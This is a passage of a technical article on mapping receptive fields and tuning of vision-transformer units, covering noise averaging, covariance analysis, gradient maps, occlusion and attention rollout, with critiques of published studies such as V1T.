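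If the two weights are 0.3 and 0.1 instead, the estimated ratio is 2.98, close enough to the true ratio of 3. We would expect small weights when a unit depends on dozens of pixels. Having many pixels also helps because, as Chichilnisky explains, a sum of many independent draws is nearly Gaussian whatever distribution the draws come from. Uniform noise is therefore probably harmless for a unit whose receptive field is several pixels wide in each direction, but riskier for one that depends on a handful of pixels.

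Experimenters like uniform noise because it has more contrast than Gaussian noise. For pixels that run from 0 to 1, its standard deviation is 0.29. *Modern Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Are Pareidolic* (2026) uses Gaussian pixels with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.2, and sets values outside the range to the nearest limit. This changes only about 1.2% of the pixels, so the noise stays close to Gaussian, but it has about a third less contrast than uniform noise.

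### The artificial receptive fields of V1T

Li and colleagues showed the trained model 500,000 uniform noise images of 36 × 64 pixels, the same size as the photographs it was trained on. They weighted the images by each output's response to get a map they called an artificial receptive field (aRF). To estimate its size, they took the absolute value at every pixel, fitted a two-dimensional Gaussian, and dropped the worst 5% of the fits. They did the same with a convolutional model. They trained both models without the running and pupil measurements, so those can't account for any difference between them.

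| Model | Mean width of the fitted Gaussian in the two directions (pixels) |
|---|---|
| V1T | 3.0 and 2.6 |
| Convolutional network | 5.1 and 3.1 |

Multiplying the two widths shows that the transformer's fitted fields cover about half the area of the convolutional network's, with most of the difference in one direction. The architectures alone would suggest otherwise, since attention lets each output of V1T draw on the whole photograph. This comparison doesn't show whether the neurons' own fields are this narrow.

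### How many images a map needs

An average over a finite number of noise images contains sampling error, and a rough formula for it is easy to derive. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of the unit's responses, and let $\lambda$ be the linear share, the fraction of the response variance that a weighted sum of the pixels can explain. If $k$ pixels make up the field and contribute equally, each has a true map value of size $\sigma s\sqrt{\lambda/k}$. The sampling error at any pixel, inside the field or outside it, has a standard deviation of about $\sigma s/\sqrt{N}$. Dividing the first by the second gives the signal-to-noise ratio per pixel:

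$$\text{SNR} \approx \sqrt{\frac{\lambda N}{k}}$$

For V1T, 50 pixels is a reasonable value for $k$. If the published widths are standard deviations, the fitted Gaussian has the same volume as a flat patch of $2\pi \times 3.0 \times 2.6 \approx 49$ pixels at its peak height. If the linear share is only 5%, the ratio with 500,000 images is $\sqrt{0.05 \times 500{,}000/50} \approx 22$, and the field stands out clearly.

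With 5,000 images the ratio is 2.2. At that ratio, chance alone will push about 57 of the roughly 2,250 pixels outside the field past the level of a typical pixel inside it. The map would contain more false field pixels than real ones, and only the scatter of the false ones would distinguish them. Each mouse saw about 5,000 photographs, so replacing the photographs with noise would produce a poor map even for a cell with no trial-to-trial variability.

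The number of pixels in the whole image also matters. Summed over the map, the squared signal is $\lambda N/d$ times the squared error, or about 11 times for 500,000 images and 0.11 times for 5,000. The cosine similarity between the measured and true maps (1 for identical patterns, 0 for unrelated ones) is 0.96 with 500,000 images and 0.31 with 5,000. This fits the rule in Simoncelli and colleagues that the estimate improves with the number of spikes per stimulus dimension.

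Some units need fewer noise images. In *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks*, Borji and Lin (2019) fed noise images of only 784 pixels to a small convolutional network that classifies handwritten digits, then averaged the images that the network assigned to each digit. The averages began to look like digits after about 10,000 images.

Mapping receptive fields in an image-trained transformer is much more demanding, because a 224 × 224 greyscale image has 50,176 pixels. With 500,000 images and a 5% linear share, a unit whose field is exactly one 16 × 16-pixel patch would have a ratio of about 10, while a unit that pooled the whole image evenly would have a ratio of 0.7. Raising the latter ratio to 22 would take about 500 million images.

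The usual solution is coarser noise, made of squares several pixels wide. Larger squares leave fewer values to estimate and drive many units more strongly. Suppose a unit responds to the average brightness of a 16×16-pixel patch. Independent pixels mostly cancel, so the average has a standard deviation of only $\sigma/16$, compared with $\sigma$ when a single square fills the patch. But Simoncelli and colleagues point out that large squares give a coarse filter, and a unit tuned to fine stripes inside the patch wouldn't respond to them at all.

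### Why the responses have to be centred

The formula printed for V1T's aRFs weights each image by the raw response, without subtracting the mean. In the limit of infinite data and noise with zero mean, this makes no difference. With a finite number of images,

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_n r_n\mathbf{x}_n = \hat{\mathbf{a}} + \bar{r}\,\bar{\mathbf{x}}$$

where $\bar{\mathbf{x}}$ is the plain average of the noise images. That average is never perfectly flat. Each of its pixels is off by about $\sigma/\sqrt{N}$, and multiplying by the mean response adds a noise picture to the map. The total error grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1 + \bar{r}^2/s^2}$.

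If the mean response is three times the standard deviation, the error roughly triples and the signal-to-noise ratio in the V1T example drops from 22 to 7. If the mean is ten times the standard deviation, the signal-to-noise ratio drops to 2.2, and the 500,000 images are worth no more than 5,000. A mean this large relative to the standard deviation is quite possible in V1T. Its outputs are always positive, and noise images resemble one another far more than photographs do, so the responses may vary little around their mean.

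Subtracting the map's own mean afterwards doesn't fix an uncentred map. When the pixels run from 0 to 1, $\bar{\mathbf{x}}$ is about 0.5 everywhere, which adds a large constant to the map. Subtracting the map's mean removes that constant but leaves the error from the deviations from 0.5, which differ from pixel to pixel. With 500,000 images these deviations are only about 0.0004, but the signal is small as well. In the example with a mean ten times the standard deviation, the leftover error is $0.004s$ per pixel and the true map value is $0.009s$.

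The leftover picture is the same for every unit, apart from its strength, so it would make the maps of unrelated units look alike, and averaging over units wouldn't remove it. Either centring the responses or subtracting $\bar{\mathbf{x}}$ from each image easily removes it. If Li and colleagues' code follows the printed formula, their maps are noisier than maps from half a million images should be, and the widths of the two models may be affected unequally.

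### Units that give an empty map

Some units depend strongly on the image but still produce a blank average, however many images are used. The simplest such unit squares the output of a filter, $r = (\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x})^2$. It responds equally to an image $\mathbf{x}$ and its negative $-\mathbf{x}$, in which light and dark are exchanged. In noise that is symmetric about zero, both images are equally likely, so they cancel in the average. Stein's lemma gives the same result, because the gradient is $2(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{w}$ and $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}$ has mean zero.

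Many cells in V1, called complex cells, behave roughly like this. They respond to a stripe of the right orientation whether it is light or dark, and the standard "energy model" describes them by adding the squared outputs of two filters. A vision transformer could easily contain similar units, since an edge is useful for recognizing objects whichever side is brighter.

Spike-triggered covariance recovers the filters from such units. Instead of averaging the images, it averages the products of all pairs of pixels:

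$$C = \frac{1}{N}\sum_n (r_n - \bar{r})\,\mathbf{x}_n\mathbf{x}_n^\top$$

Applying the integration by parts twice shows that for Gaussian noise the expected value of $C$ is $\sigma^4$ times the mean matrix of second derivatives of the response. For the squared filter that matrix is $2\mathbf{w}\mathbf{w}^\top$, so $C$ tends to $2\sigma^4\mathbf{w}\mathbf{w}^\top$, whose only eigenvector with a nonzero eigenvalue is $\mathbf{w}$, up to sign and length. In general, each eigenvector of $C$ is an image. If its eigenvalue is positive, the unit responds more when the stimulus contains a lot of that pattern, in either polarity. If its eigenvalue is negative, the pattern suppresses the unit.

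*Neural Logic, Invariance, and the Retina* (2026) simulates a unit with an even response of this kind. The spike-triggered average had a correlation of 0.061 with the true filter, while the leading direction of the covariance had a correlation of 0.989. Simoncelli and colleagues simulated the full energy model using 50,000 stimuli and filters of 48 values each. Two of the 48 eigenvalues were clearly separated from the rest. With two filters, though, the corresponding eigenvectors are perpendicular patterns that span the same plane as the filters but may not be the filters themselves.

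*Fundamental principles of cortical computation* (2016) applies the method to artificial units in a network built to imitate the cortex, using 500,000 random colour frames of 10 × 10 pixels. Each unit in the network's "complex" layer had several excitatory patterns that shared an orientation but differed in the position of their light and dark stripes, as expected of complex cells.

The covariance method depends more on Gaussian noise than the average does. For the squared filter, uniform noise gives $2\sigma^4\mathbf{w}\mathbf{w}^\top$ minus a diagonal matrix with entries $1.2\,\sigma^4 w_i^2$, which creates spurious eigenvectors. The error is about 1% of the main eigenvalue when 50 pixels contribute equally, but it is large when two or three dominate. The matrix is also large, with about 2.7 million distinct entries for V1T's images and about 1.3 billion for a $224 \times 224$ greyscale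 image. To tell real eigenvalues from sampling error, an experimenter can repeatedly shuffle the responses among the images, recompute the matrix each time, and keep only the original eigenvalues that fall outside the shuffled range.

The diagonal of $C$ is a quick first check because it needs only one number per pixel. Computing it is equivalent to ordinary reverse correlation on the squared pixel values. For a squared filter and Gaussian noise, the diagonal is proportional to $w_i^2$, so it shows which pixels affect the unit but not what pattern the unit responds to. If neither the average nor the covariance shows any structure, the unit may still depend on the image in some more complicated way. Simoncelli and colleagues mention estimators based on mutual information that can detect almost any dependence and don't require Gaussian stimuli, but they take more computation.

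### Noise is unlike the images the network learned from

Neighbouring pixels usually have similar brightness in a photograph but are unrelated in white noise. Training a network on photographs does not train it to respond to noise in any particular way.

Some units may hardly respond to noise. *Learning quadratic receptive fields from neural responses to natural stimuli* (2012) raises this problem for biological neurons, adding that even a neuron that does respond to Gaussian noise may have mechanisms that only natural structure brings out. Borji and Lin's results on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, suggest how severe the problem can be in networks. They gave several trained convolutional networks a million noise images, made from small striped patterns in combinations typical of photographs rather than from white noise. ResNet152 assigned none of the images to 564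 of the 1,000 categories, and DenseNet201 assigned none to 998, so those categories had no images to average. The size of the images probably made the problem worse, since they measured 32 × 32 pixels and the networks had learned from images of 224 × 224.

Transformers may also produce their own patterns in response to noise. *Modern Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Are Pareidolic* describes a test of DINOv3 and other trained models on a single noise image of 448 × 448 pixels, using the patch tokens' keys in the last layer. The pixels are independent and the patches don't overlap, so any similarity between neighbouring tokens' keys comes from the model. If such a pattern is the same for every noise image, it is part of each unit's mean response, and centring removes it. If it changes from image to image, it adds variance that a linear map can't explain, which lowers $\lambda$ and raises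 the number of images needed.

Noise with more natural structure often drives units better, but the plain average then takes on the structure of the noise. If the pixels have covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the average tends to $\Sigma$ times the mean gradient, which is a blurred version of the field. Borji and Lin give the standard correction, which is to multiply the average by the inverse of $\Sigma$. This correction is equivalent to an ordinary linear regression of the responses on the pixels. It amplifies errors in patterns that the noise rarely contains, and it can't recover patterns that the noise never contains.

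Borji and Lin's own tests of structured noise had mixed results. They used the averaged images as templates and assigned each test picture to the template it matched best. Structured noise raised accuracy on handwritten digits from 25.8% to 35.5%, but lowered it slightly on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, from 23.7% to 21.7%. The gain on digits is hard to interpret because they built that noise from components of digit images, so an average of it would look somewhat like a digit even if the network contributed little. In a transformer, backpropagation offers another way round the problem, since it can compute a unit's gradient on photographs directly.

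### One blob per unit

The Gaussian fit assumes that every field is one blob with a centre and two widths, an assumption the map itself doesn't need. One blob suits most V1 cells but not necessarily a transformer unit. Attention can connect distant patches, so a unit could depend on two separate regions. A fit to such a map will either cover only one region or stretch across both and put its centre in between, where the unit may have no weight. Dropping the worst 5% of fits tends to remove these units, so the mean widths for V1T describe the outputs that a single blob fits reasonably well.

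A faint, widespread field is even easier to miss. Suppose an output of V1T had its 49-pixel blob and also a weight of one twentieth of the peak at each of the other 2,255 pixels. The faint weights would add up to about 113 times the peak, more than twice the blob's total of 49. The fitted width could still be about 3 pixels, particularly if the fit includes a constant background. The narrow widths are therefore evidence that V1T's outputs have a concentrated centre, but much weaker evidence that the outputs do not depend on the rest of the image.

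Taking absolute values also has drawbacks. It turns a field with a bright strip and two dark flanks into three bright ridges, so the fitted width covers all three and the map no longer shows the layout that explains the cell's preferred orientation. It also turns sampling error, which would otherwise average out to zero, into a positive background of about 0.8 times the error's standard deviation. In a noisy map, this background can hide the field's weak edges or, if the fitted Gaussian has no constant term, make the fit too wide.

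It is safer to keep the signed map and check its reliability before fitting anything. Computing a map from each half of the noise images and correlating the two maps tests this without assuming any shape. In the example with a 5% linear share and 500,000 images, the correlation over all 2,304 pixels should be about 0.84. With 5,000 images it should be 0.05, and a Gaussian fitted to that map would mostly describe noise.

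## Mapping a receptive field with gradients, local stimuli and attention

Noise averaging estimates a unit's mean gradient at each pixel. Anyone who has the network's weights can compute the gradient directly, for photographs as well as noise images. For a unit that takes a weighted sum over a 224 × 224 greyscale image, noise averaging would need about 24 million images to reach a signal-to-noise ratio of 22 per pixel, whereas one backward pass gives the unit's weights exactly.

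A gradient describes the effect of a very small change. Showing a stimulus in one place at a time, or covering one place at a time, tests larger changes and can give a different map of the same unit. A transformer's attention weights are also easy to display, but they are often misread.

### The effective receptive field

Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, defined a unit's effective receptive field as the region of pixels with a non-negligible effect on it. They measured the effect of each pixel $x_i$ on the unit's value $y$ by the partial derivative $\partial y/\partial x_i$. To compute it, they set the gradient to 1 at the chosen output and 0 at all others, then backpropagated to the pixels.

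In a convolutional network, the effective field turned out to be much smaller than the theoretical one. Take $n$ layers of $k \times k$ filters with equal weights and no nonlinearity. A pixel's gradient is then proportional to the number of paths from that pixel to the unit. Central pixels have many paths and corner pixels have one. Along each axis, a path is a sum of $n$ steps with $k$ possible values each, so the counts follow a nearly Gaussian curve with standard deviation

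$$\sqrt{\frac{n(k^2-1)}{12}}$$

For 20 layers of 3 × 3 filters, the theoretical receptive field is 41 pixels wide, but the effective field has a standard deviation of only 3.7 pixels. The theoretical width grows with the number of layers $n$ and the effective width with $\sqrt{n}$, so the effective field takes up a smaller share of the theoretical one as the network gets deeper. Luo and colleagues confirmed this in simulated networks, where the effective width grew roughly as $n^{0.56}$.

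This derivation doesn't apply to transformers, whose architecture doesn't force the weight to decrease with distance. However, Luo and colleagues also found that skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged, make effective fields smaller. The residual stream is a chain of such connections, and at each token it starts from that token's own patch.

### The procedure for a transformer

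1. Choose a layer and a token, usually one near the centre so that the image border doesn't cut off the field.
2. Reduce the token to one number $r$. This can be a single unit, such as an MLP neuron or an autoencoder feature, or the sum of all the token's channels.
3. Backpropagate $r$ to the pixels of image $\mathbf{x}_n$.
4. Take the absolute value of the gradient at every pixel and add up the colour channels.
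5. Average over many images:

$$E_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left|\frac{\partial r(\mathbf{x}_n)}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

6. Summarise the width. Divide the map by its total to get weights $p_i$ that sum to one, find their centre of mass $\mathbf{c}$, and compute the spatial variance $V = \sum_i p_i\,\lVert\mathbf{s}_i - \mathbf{c}\rVert^2$, where $\mathbf{s}_i$ is the position of pixel $i$.

Taking absolute values in step 4 stops gradients of opposite sign from cancelling. A unit that squares the output of a filter $\mathbf{w}$ has an empty noise average, but its map of absolute gradients is proportional to $|w_i|$ and shows the field clearly. However, the map shows only how strongly each pixel affects the response, not whether light there raises or lowers it.

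Published methods differ in how they convert gradients into a map. *Understanding Gaussian Attention Bias of Vision Transformers Using Effective Receptive Fields* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2023) averages the gradient over colour channels and then sets negative values to zero. This gives no weight to a pixel that always lowers the response, and it can erase the whole field of a unit that compares red with green in the same place. *SF-Mamba* (2026) uses squared gradients. Squaring a Gaussian-shaped map makes it about 30% narrower, so widths from the two methods aren't comparable.

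Summing the channels in step 2 is also a problem because the sum is the only combination of channels that has no effect on later layers. In a standard vision transformer, every later layer receives the residual stream through a layer normalisation, which starts by subtracting the mean over a token's channels. The sum's receptive field may well resemble those of other combinations, but an experimenter has to check that. It is safer to give each channel a random sign, drawn afresh for every image, and average the squared gradients. On average, this gives the sum of the squared gradients of all the channels, which doesn't change if the residual stream is rotated.

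Spatial variance also needs careful interpretation, because fields with different shapes can have similar variances. In a 64 × 64 image with 8 × 8 patches, a field that covers one patch evenly has a variance of about 10 square pixels, and one that covers the whole image evenly has about 680. Suppose a central token has 90% of its weight on its own patch and 10% spread evenly over the image. Its variance is about 80, close to that of a compact Gaussian blob with a standard deviation of 6 pixels. The share of the weight on the token's own patch distinguishes the two and takes no extra work to report.

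### What gradient maps have found

Kim, Choi and colleagues mapped the receptive field of the central patch token after the last layer of several trained vision transformers. In ViT-B models with patches of 32, 16 and 8 pixels, the token's own patch contributed most. The rest of the image contributed more weakly, and neighbouring patches contributed more than distant ones.

That preference for near patches depends on position embeddings. When Kim, Choi and colleagues replaced a trained model's position embeddings with random values, neighbouring patches contributed no more than distant ones. They also studied models that instead add a learned position term to the attention scores. In the base-sized model, the term for the central patch fitted a two-dimensional Gaussian reasonably well in the first ten layers ($R^2$ between 0.57 and 0.91), usually with a standard deviation of 4 to 7 patches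 on a grid 14 patches wide. The last two layers showed no such pattern. Together, the two results are good evidence that the network learns which patches are close, although replacing a trained network's embeddings also disrupts much else in it.

Larger trained models had wider fields, whereas untrained models of different sizes looked alike. Kim, Choi and colleagues concluded that both training and size widen the field. The untrained comparison is doubtful because their recipe averages the channels after the final layer normalisation. In an untrained network, the learned gains normally all start at one, so that average and its gradient are zero for every image. If their code follows the printed recipe, the untrained maps show magnified rounding errors.

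Huang, Kotar and colleagues (2024), in *Are ViTs as global as we think?*, compared trained and untrained transformers with convolutional networks, layer by layer. They took absolute gradients from the central part of each layer and, in effect, divided the total weight of the resulting map by its peak. They also measured each attention layer before and after the network adds the layer's output to the residual stream.

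After the attention output was added to the residual stream, both trained and untrained transformers depended mainly on the central patches. Before the addition, the untrained attention output depended almost evenly on the whole image, apart from those patches. Training made it substantially more local, in a supervised ViT and in the original DINO. Receptive fields in the trained transformers grew with depth in a fairly similar way to those in convolutional networks. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the two measurements don't fully separate attention from the residual stream, because attention itself reads from that stream.

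This result and the wider fields that Kim, Choi and colleagues found after training can both be true despite the apparent conflict, because a token's field depends on how much information attention adds as well as where that information comes from. An untrained layer that adds a little from everywhere barely changes the map, while a trained layer that adds a lot from nearby patches widens it. Neither paper reports how much attention adds, so this explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

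Training can also create a progression from small to large fields. In *Transformers Self-Organize Like Newborn Visual Systems When Trained in Prenatal Worlds*, Pandey, Wood and Wood (2026) trained small vision transformers, with four to six layers, on simulated retinal waves, the bursts of activity that sweep across the retina before birth. The networks learned to give similar outputs to frames within 300 milliseconds of each other. After training on up to 160,000 frames, their receptive fields grew larger from layer to layer, and more training frames led to larger fields. Field size hardly increased across layers in untrained networks, and networks trained on the same frames in scrambled order looked like untrained ones. The effect therefore depends on smooth change over time as well as exposure to the images.

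The scrambled control is convincing, but the size measurements are less so. Pandey and colleagues used 29 frames of a single object rotating on a white background, which resemble neither retinal waves nor natural scenes. They mapped a block of three or four tokens in each direction, so even a perfectly local network would have a field 24 to 32 pixels wide in a 64-pixel image. They also subtracted the map's smallest value before computing the spatial variance. This removes any part of the field that is uniform across the image, which could include a faint global contribution.

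Several papers on new architectures show effective receptive fields for comparison, but their descriptions conflict. *VisionHOPE* (2026) averages positive gradients over 50,000 validation images and describes the field of DeiT-S, a small vision transformer, as concentrated around the centre. *MFil-Mamba* (2026) calls the same model's field centralised but global. It also describes the field of Swin, which restricts attention to windows, as local, whereas Kim, Choi and colleagues found it wider than that of an ordinary ViT. Differences in the layers measured and the colour scales used may explain much of the disagreement. The numbers matter more than the picture, because a picture of a field with a strong peak and a faint background can support either description.

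### Showing a stimulus in one place at a time

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) studies use a modern counterpart to Hubel and Wiesel's spot of light. fMRI measures blood-oxygen changes in small cubes of brain tissue called voxels. Each voxel contains many neurons, so researchers map its population receptive field (pRF), the region of the visual field that drives the voxel as a whole. In *CNeuroMod-THINGS, a densely-sampled fMRI dataset for visual neuroscience* (2025), people watched a patterned image through a ring, bar or wedge that moved slowly across the screen, with a separate five-minute run for each shape.

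The usual model, from Dumoulin and Wandell, represents the pRF as a Gaussian. It predicts the voxel's response from the overlap between the Gaussian and the visible part of the screen, after allowing for the slow blood response. *Neural network-based encoding in free-viewing fMRI with gaze-aware models* (2026) describes the fit, which searches a coarse set of positions and sizes and then refines the best one. *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) avoids the special scan by training a convolutional network to predict fMRI responses to photographs and estimating the pRF from a gradient-based map of the network. For four locations in V1, the correlations between the network's predictions and the measured responses ranged from 0.22 to 0.63, so the map for the worst-predicted location is weak evidence about the brain.

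*Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues, 2026) applied pRF-style mapping to model units. The model, Topo-Omni, is a version of a trained network for video, sound and text, and its vision part is a vision transformer. A learned linear map after each layer assigns the channels to positions on a flat sheet, and an added training objective encourages neighbours to respond similarly.

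They showed the model wedges at different angles around the centre and rings at different distances from it. Each shape revealed part of a pattern, and the rest of the image was plain grey. They used 15 patterns per shape. They smoothed the responses across the sheet, averaged them over the patterns, and took the wedge and the ring with the largest response as each unit's preferred angle and distance. They then used a statistical test to remove units whose responses didn't differ reliably between shapes. Part of the sheet showed smooth maps of angle and distance, although nobody had trained the model to produce them. Unlike in the brain, the maps had no clear pinwheels (points around which preferences rotate), and preferred distance did not increase across processing stages.

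Smoothing limits what these maps can show about receptive fields, because it creates some of the smoothness seen in them. With the kernel that AlKhamissi and colleagues used, neighbouring units with unrelated responses would correlate at about 0.92 after smoothing. Running the same analysis on a shuffled sheet would show how much of the maps' smoothness comes from the smoothing alone.

The other problem is that each unit is an average over the tokens in a two-second window, which for a still image appears to mean all its patches. This averaging removes information about location unless the channel behaves differently at different positions. An apparent preference for a location could then come from some other difference between the stimuli. An outer ring usually covers more of the image than an inner one, and the straight borders of a wedge change orientation as it rotates. A unit tuned to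 orientation would therefore seem to prefer wedges at a certain angle. This artefact is easy to detect because the unit would respond equally to wedges on opposite sides of the centre, whose borders have the same orientation.

For a single token, small squares work better than wedges. Showing 15 patterns at each of the 196 patch positions in a 224 × 224 image takes 2,940 forward passes, which map every unit in the network at once. Horizontal and vertical bars need 420 passes, but they give only the field's profile along each axis. They can't, for example, distinguish a unit that depends on the top-left and bottom-right corners from one that depends on the other two. With either stimulus, the experimenter should subtract the response to a plain grey image and watch for outlier tokens, which tend to form on plain patches.

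### Covering one place at a time

Occlusion reverses the procedure. The experimenter starts with a photograph, covers one patch, and records how much the unit's response changes:

$$O_p = r(\mathbf{x}) - r(\mathbf{x} \text{ with patch } p \text{ covered})$$

With 196 patches, a map for one photograph takes 197 forward passes, one for the unchanged image and one for each patch, and the same passes give maps for every unit. Because the experimenter changes only that patch and keeps everything else fixed, $O_p$ directly measures what patch $p$ contributes in the context of that photograph. Averaging $|O_p|$ over photographs gives a receptive field.

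Occlusion also detects effects that gradients miss when a unit is near its maximum. Suppose a unit's response is a logistic function of the evidence for an edge, and one patch supplies all of that evidence, with a value of 6. The response is 0.998 and its slope is only 0.002, so a gradient map would barely show the patch. Covering the patch would reduce the evidence to 0 and the response to 0.5.

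Covering part of the photograph with a grey square adds four edges, and a unit tuned to edges may respond to them. Repeating the measurement with a blurred patch, or with a patch from another photograph, shows whether the result depends on the filling. A vision transformer can also run with a token left out, which adds no edges but gives the network an incomplete sequence, a type of input it may not have been trained on.

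Occlusion can miss patches that carry the same information. For example, a unit might respond if either of two patches contains an eye. With both eyes visible, covering one changes nothing, so the map is blank, even though either eye alone would activate the unit fully. If a unit requires both eyes, covering either one stops its response, and showing either one alone does not activate it. Covering patches in combination would reveal both kinds of unit, but the number of combinations grows very quickly. *AtMan* (2023) puts the number of forward passes needed for LIME and SHAP, two popular methods that perturb inputs in many combinations, at several hundred thousand.

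### Attention rollout

Attention weights seem to offer a receptive field for free, since they record how much each token takes from every other token. But in a deep layer those other tokens already contain a mixture. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to trace the mixture back to the input. For each layer, they average the attention matrix $W_\ell$ over heads and mix it equally with the identity matrix $I$, which stands for the residual connection. Then they multiply the layers together:

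$$R = A_L A_{L-1}\cdots A_1, \qquad A_\ell = \tfrac{1}{2}W_\ell + \tfrac{1}{2}I$$

Each row of $R$ has positive entries that sum to one. With patch tokens, a row can be displayed as a map over the image.

Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on text. They trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether a missing verb should be singular or plural, then replaced the words of each sentence one at a time with a blank marker, the textual version of occlusion. In the last layer, rollout from the class token had an average rank correlation of 0.71 with the effect of blanking, compared with 0.29 for raw attention. The correlations with input gradients were 0.54 for rollout and 0.46 for raw attention. On a larger model trained to classify film reviews by sentiment, rollout's correlation with the gradients was only 0.13. They warned that the method makes many simplifying assumptions.

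Because of these assumptions, the map cannot be treated as a unit's receptive field. Rollout omits the value vectors, so a token can receive a large attention weight while passing on nothing that the unit uses. It also omits the MLPs and normalisation, and it gives every channel at a token the same map, so an edge detector and a colour detector at the same token would appear to have identical receptive fields.

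The equal mixing in each layer is a further source of error. If attention is completely even over $N$ tokens, the rollout matrix is

$$R = 2^{-L}I + (1 - 2^{-L})\,\frac{1}{N}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. After 12 layers, the residual path gives a token's own patch an extra weight of 1/4,096, so the map is practically flat. Yet the attention layers might have added almost nothing to the stream, in which case the token would still depend almost entirely on its own patch. Rollout gives the same map in both cases because it never measures the size of what each layer adds.

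Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, analyse this flattening for any attention pattern using the Dobrushin coefficient, which is half the largest total absolute difference between any two rows of $R$. When the coefficient is close to zero, all the rows are nearly the same, so the map describes the network's overall attention and hardly depends on the chosen token. In the example above, the coefficient is $2^{-L}$. Biccari and colleagues found that the rows grew more alike with depth in transformers that estimate a person's age from blood measurements. An experimenter can compute the coefficient for an image model in seconds to check whether a map is specific to its token.

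Rollout doesn't depend on the network's answer either. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) notes that it estimates how much each patch contributes to the class token, whichever class the network predicts. In *AtMan*'s test of finding objects in photographs, rollout reached a mean average precision of 43.6, compared with 65.5 for a method that suppresses attention to parts of the input and measures the effect. The comparison is somewhat unfair to rollout, because the tested model generated text and let each token attend only to earlier ones, while Abnar and Zuidema designed rollout for models without that restriction.

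### V1T's cropping test

Li and colleagues used rollout to find the parts of a photograph that drive the recorded mouse neurons. V1T's attention maps put most weight on the centre of the image. This fits the experiment, because the experimenters had centred the monitor on the neurons' combined receptive field. The position of the maps also correlated with pupil position.

Li and colleagues then tested whether the edges of the image mattered. Before shrinking the photographs to the model's input size, they cropped each side to 80% of its length, which removes 36% of the pixels. The correlation between predicted and recorded responses on single trials rose from 0.426 to 0.430. They present this as a practical use of the attention maps.

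The result suggests that the outer part of the photograph contributes little for most of these neurons. It is weak evidence for the maps, because the convolutional network, which has no attention, improved by a similar amount, and someone who knew the monitor's position could have suggested the same crop without the maps. Li and colleagues also report that the cropped V1T is 13.8% better than the convolutional network, but they compare it with the uncropped convolutional network, which scored 0.378.

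Cropping also changed the resolution. The model's input stayed at 36 × 64 pixels, so each input pixel covered 3.2 pixels of the original photograph in each direction instead of 4. The sharper centre alone could explain a gain of 0.004. Greying out the border without enlarging the centre would separate the two effects. To test the attention maps themselves, one could cover the patches with the highest weights in each photograph and compare the drop in performance with the drop from covering equally central patches with lower weights.

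Even if the map passed a test of that kind, it wouldn't be a receptive field, because Li and colleagues show one map per photograph for the whole core, and the model has more than 7,000 outputs per mouse. Gradients or occlusion can map each output separately.

### Reading disagreement between maps

| Method | What it measures | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Noise average | Mean signed gradient over noise images | Often hundreds of thousands of forward passes, shared by all units |
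| Effective receptive field | Average sensitivity to small changes in chosen images | One forward and one backward pass per image for each unit |
| Local stimuli | Response to a stimulus at one place, with nothing elsewhere | About 3,000 forward passes for 196 positions and 15 patterns, shared by all units |
| Occlusion | Change in response when one place in a photograph is covered | 197 forward passes per photograph for 196 patches, shared by all units |
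| Attention rollout | Attention weights multiplied through the layers | One forward pass per image; one map per token, none for single units |

Gradients take the least compute for mapping a few units, but not for mapping all of V1T's outputs, because each output needs its own backward pass. Covering 4 × 4-pixel squares maps more than 7,000 outputs together in 145 forward passes per photograph.

Of the methods in the table, only the signed mean gradient and the noise average divided by the variance have to agree, because they estimate the same quantity when computed on the same Gaussian noise. If they differ by more than sampling error, there is a mistake in the code. Disagreements between other methods can reveal how the unit works. If the noise average is blank but the map of absolute gradients is clear, the unit probably ignores the sign of contrast. If covering a patch changes the unit's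 response but the patch has almost no gradient, the unit is probably saturated. If a patch drives the unit when shown alone but covering it makes no difference, something elsewhere in the photograph can probably drive the unit too. Rollout doesn't measure the unit, so its disagreement with the other maps is no reason to doubt them.

Disagreement can also come from the images. If a unit's field is narrow in noise but wide in photographs, the unit may use distant context only when the image contains recognisable structure. The blobs fitted to V1T's outputs are narrow, but they were fitted to noise maps, so the outputs could still use distant context in photographs. The experimenter can check by covering everything outside the blob in photographs not used in the mapping. The blob adequately describes an output's field for those photographs if the prediction stays the same, but a change means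 that the output depends on pixels outside it.

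## Measuring what a unit is tuned to

A receptive field shows which part of the image a unit depends on, but it may not show which patterns there drive the unit. Physiologists often study this with a tuning curve, which plots a cell's response against one property of the stimulus, such as the orientation of stripes. Such curves are easy to measure in a network, but it is harder to summarise thousands of them in a few numbers without misleading readers.

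### A grating experiment

The striped patterns that Mohan and colleagues showed their networks are called gratings, and their brightness varies smoothly from light to dark. The steps of their method, IRIS, are:

1. Make gratings at 36 orientations (5° apart), four phases (positions of the stripes, a quarter of a cycle apart) and five spatial frequencies (cycles per image). This gives 720 images, all at full contrast and fading towards the edges.
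2. Run the trained network on each image and record activations at nine relative depths, from 0 for the first block to 1 for the last. This lets a 12-block network be compared with a 24-block one.
3. Average each unit's response over the patch tokens. The main units are sparse-autoencoder features, 2,048 per block, fitted on 256 photographs. Mohan and colleagues rotated the photographs at random so that the features would not inherit the uneven mix of orientations in natural scenes.
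4. Combine the four phases with the energy formula:

$$\bar r(\theta, f) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{4}\sum_{\phi} r(\theta,\phi,f)^2}$$

5. For each unit, keep the spatial frequency $f$ at which the curve is most selective.

The energy formula removes the effect of where the stripes fall. If a unit's response varies with phase as $A\cos(\phi - \phi_0)$, the four squared responses add up to $2A^2$, so the result is $A/\sqrt{2}$ whatever $\phi_0$ is.

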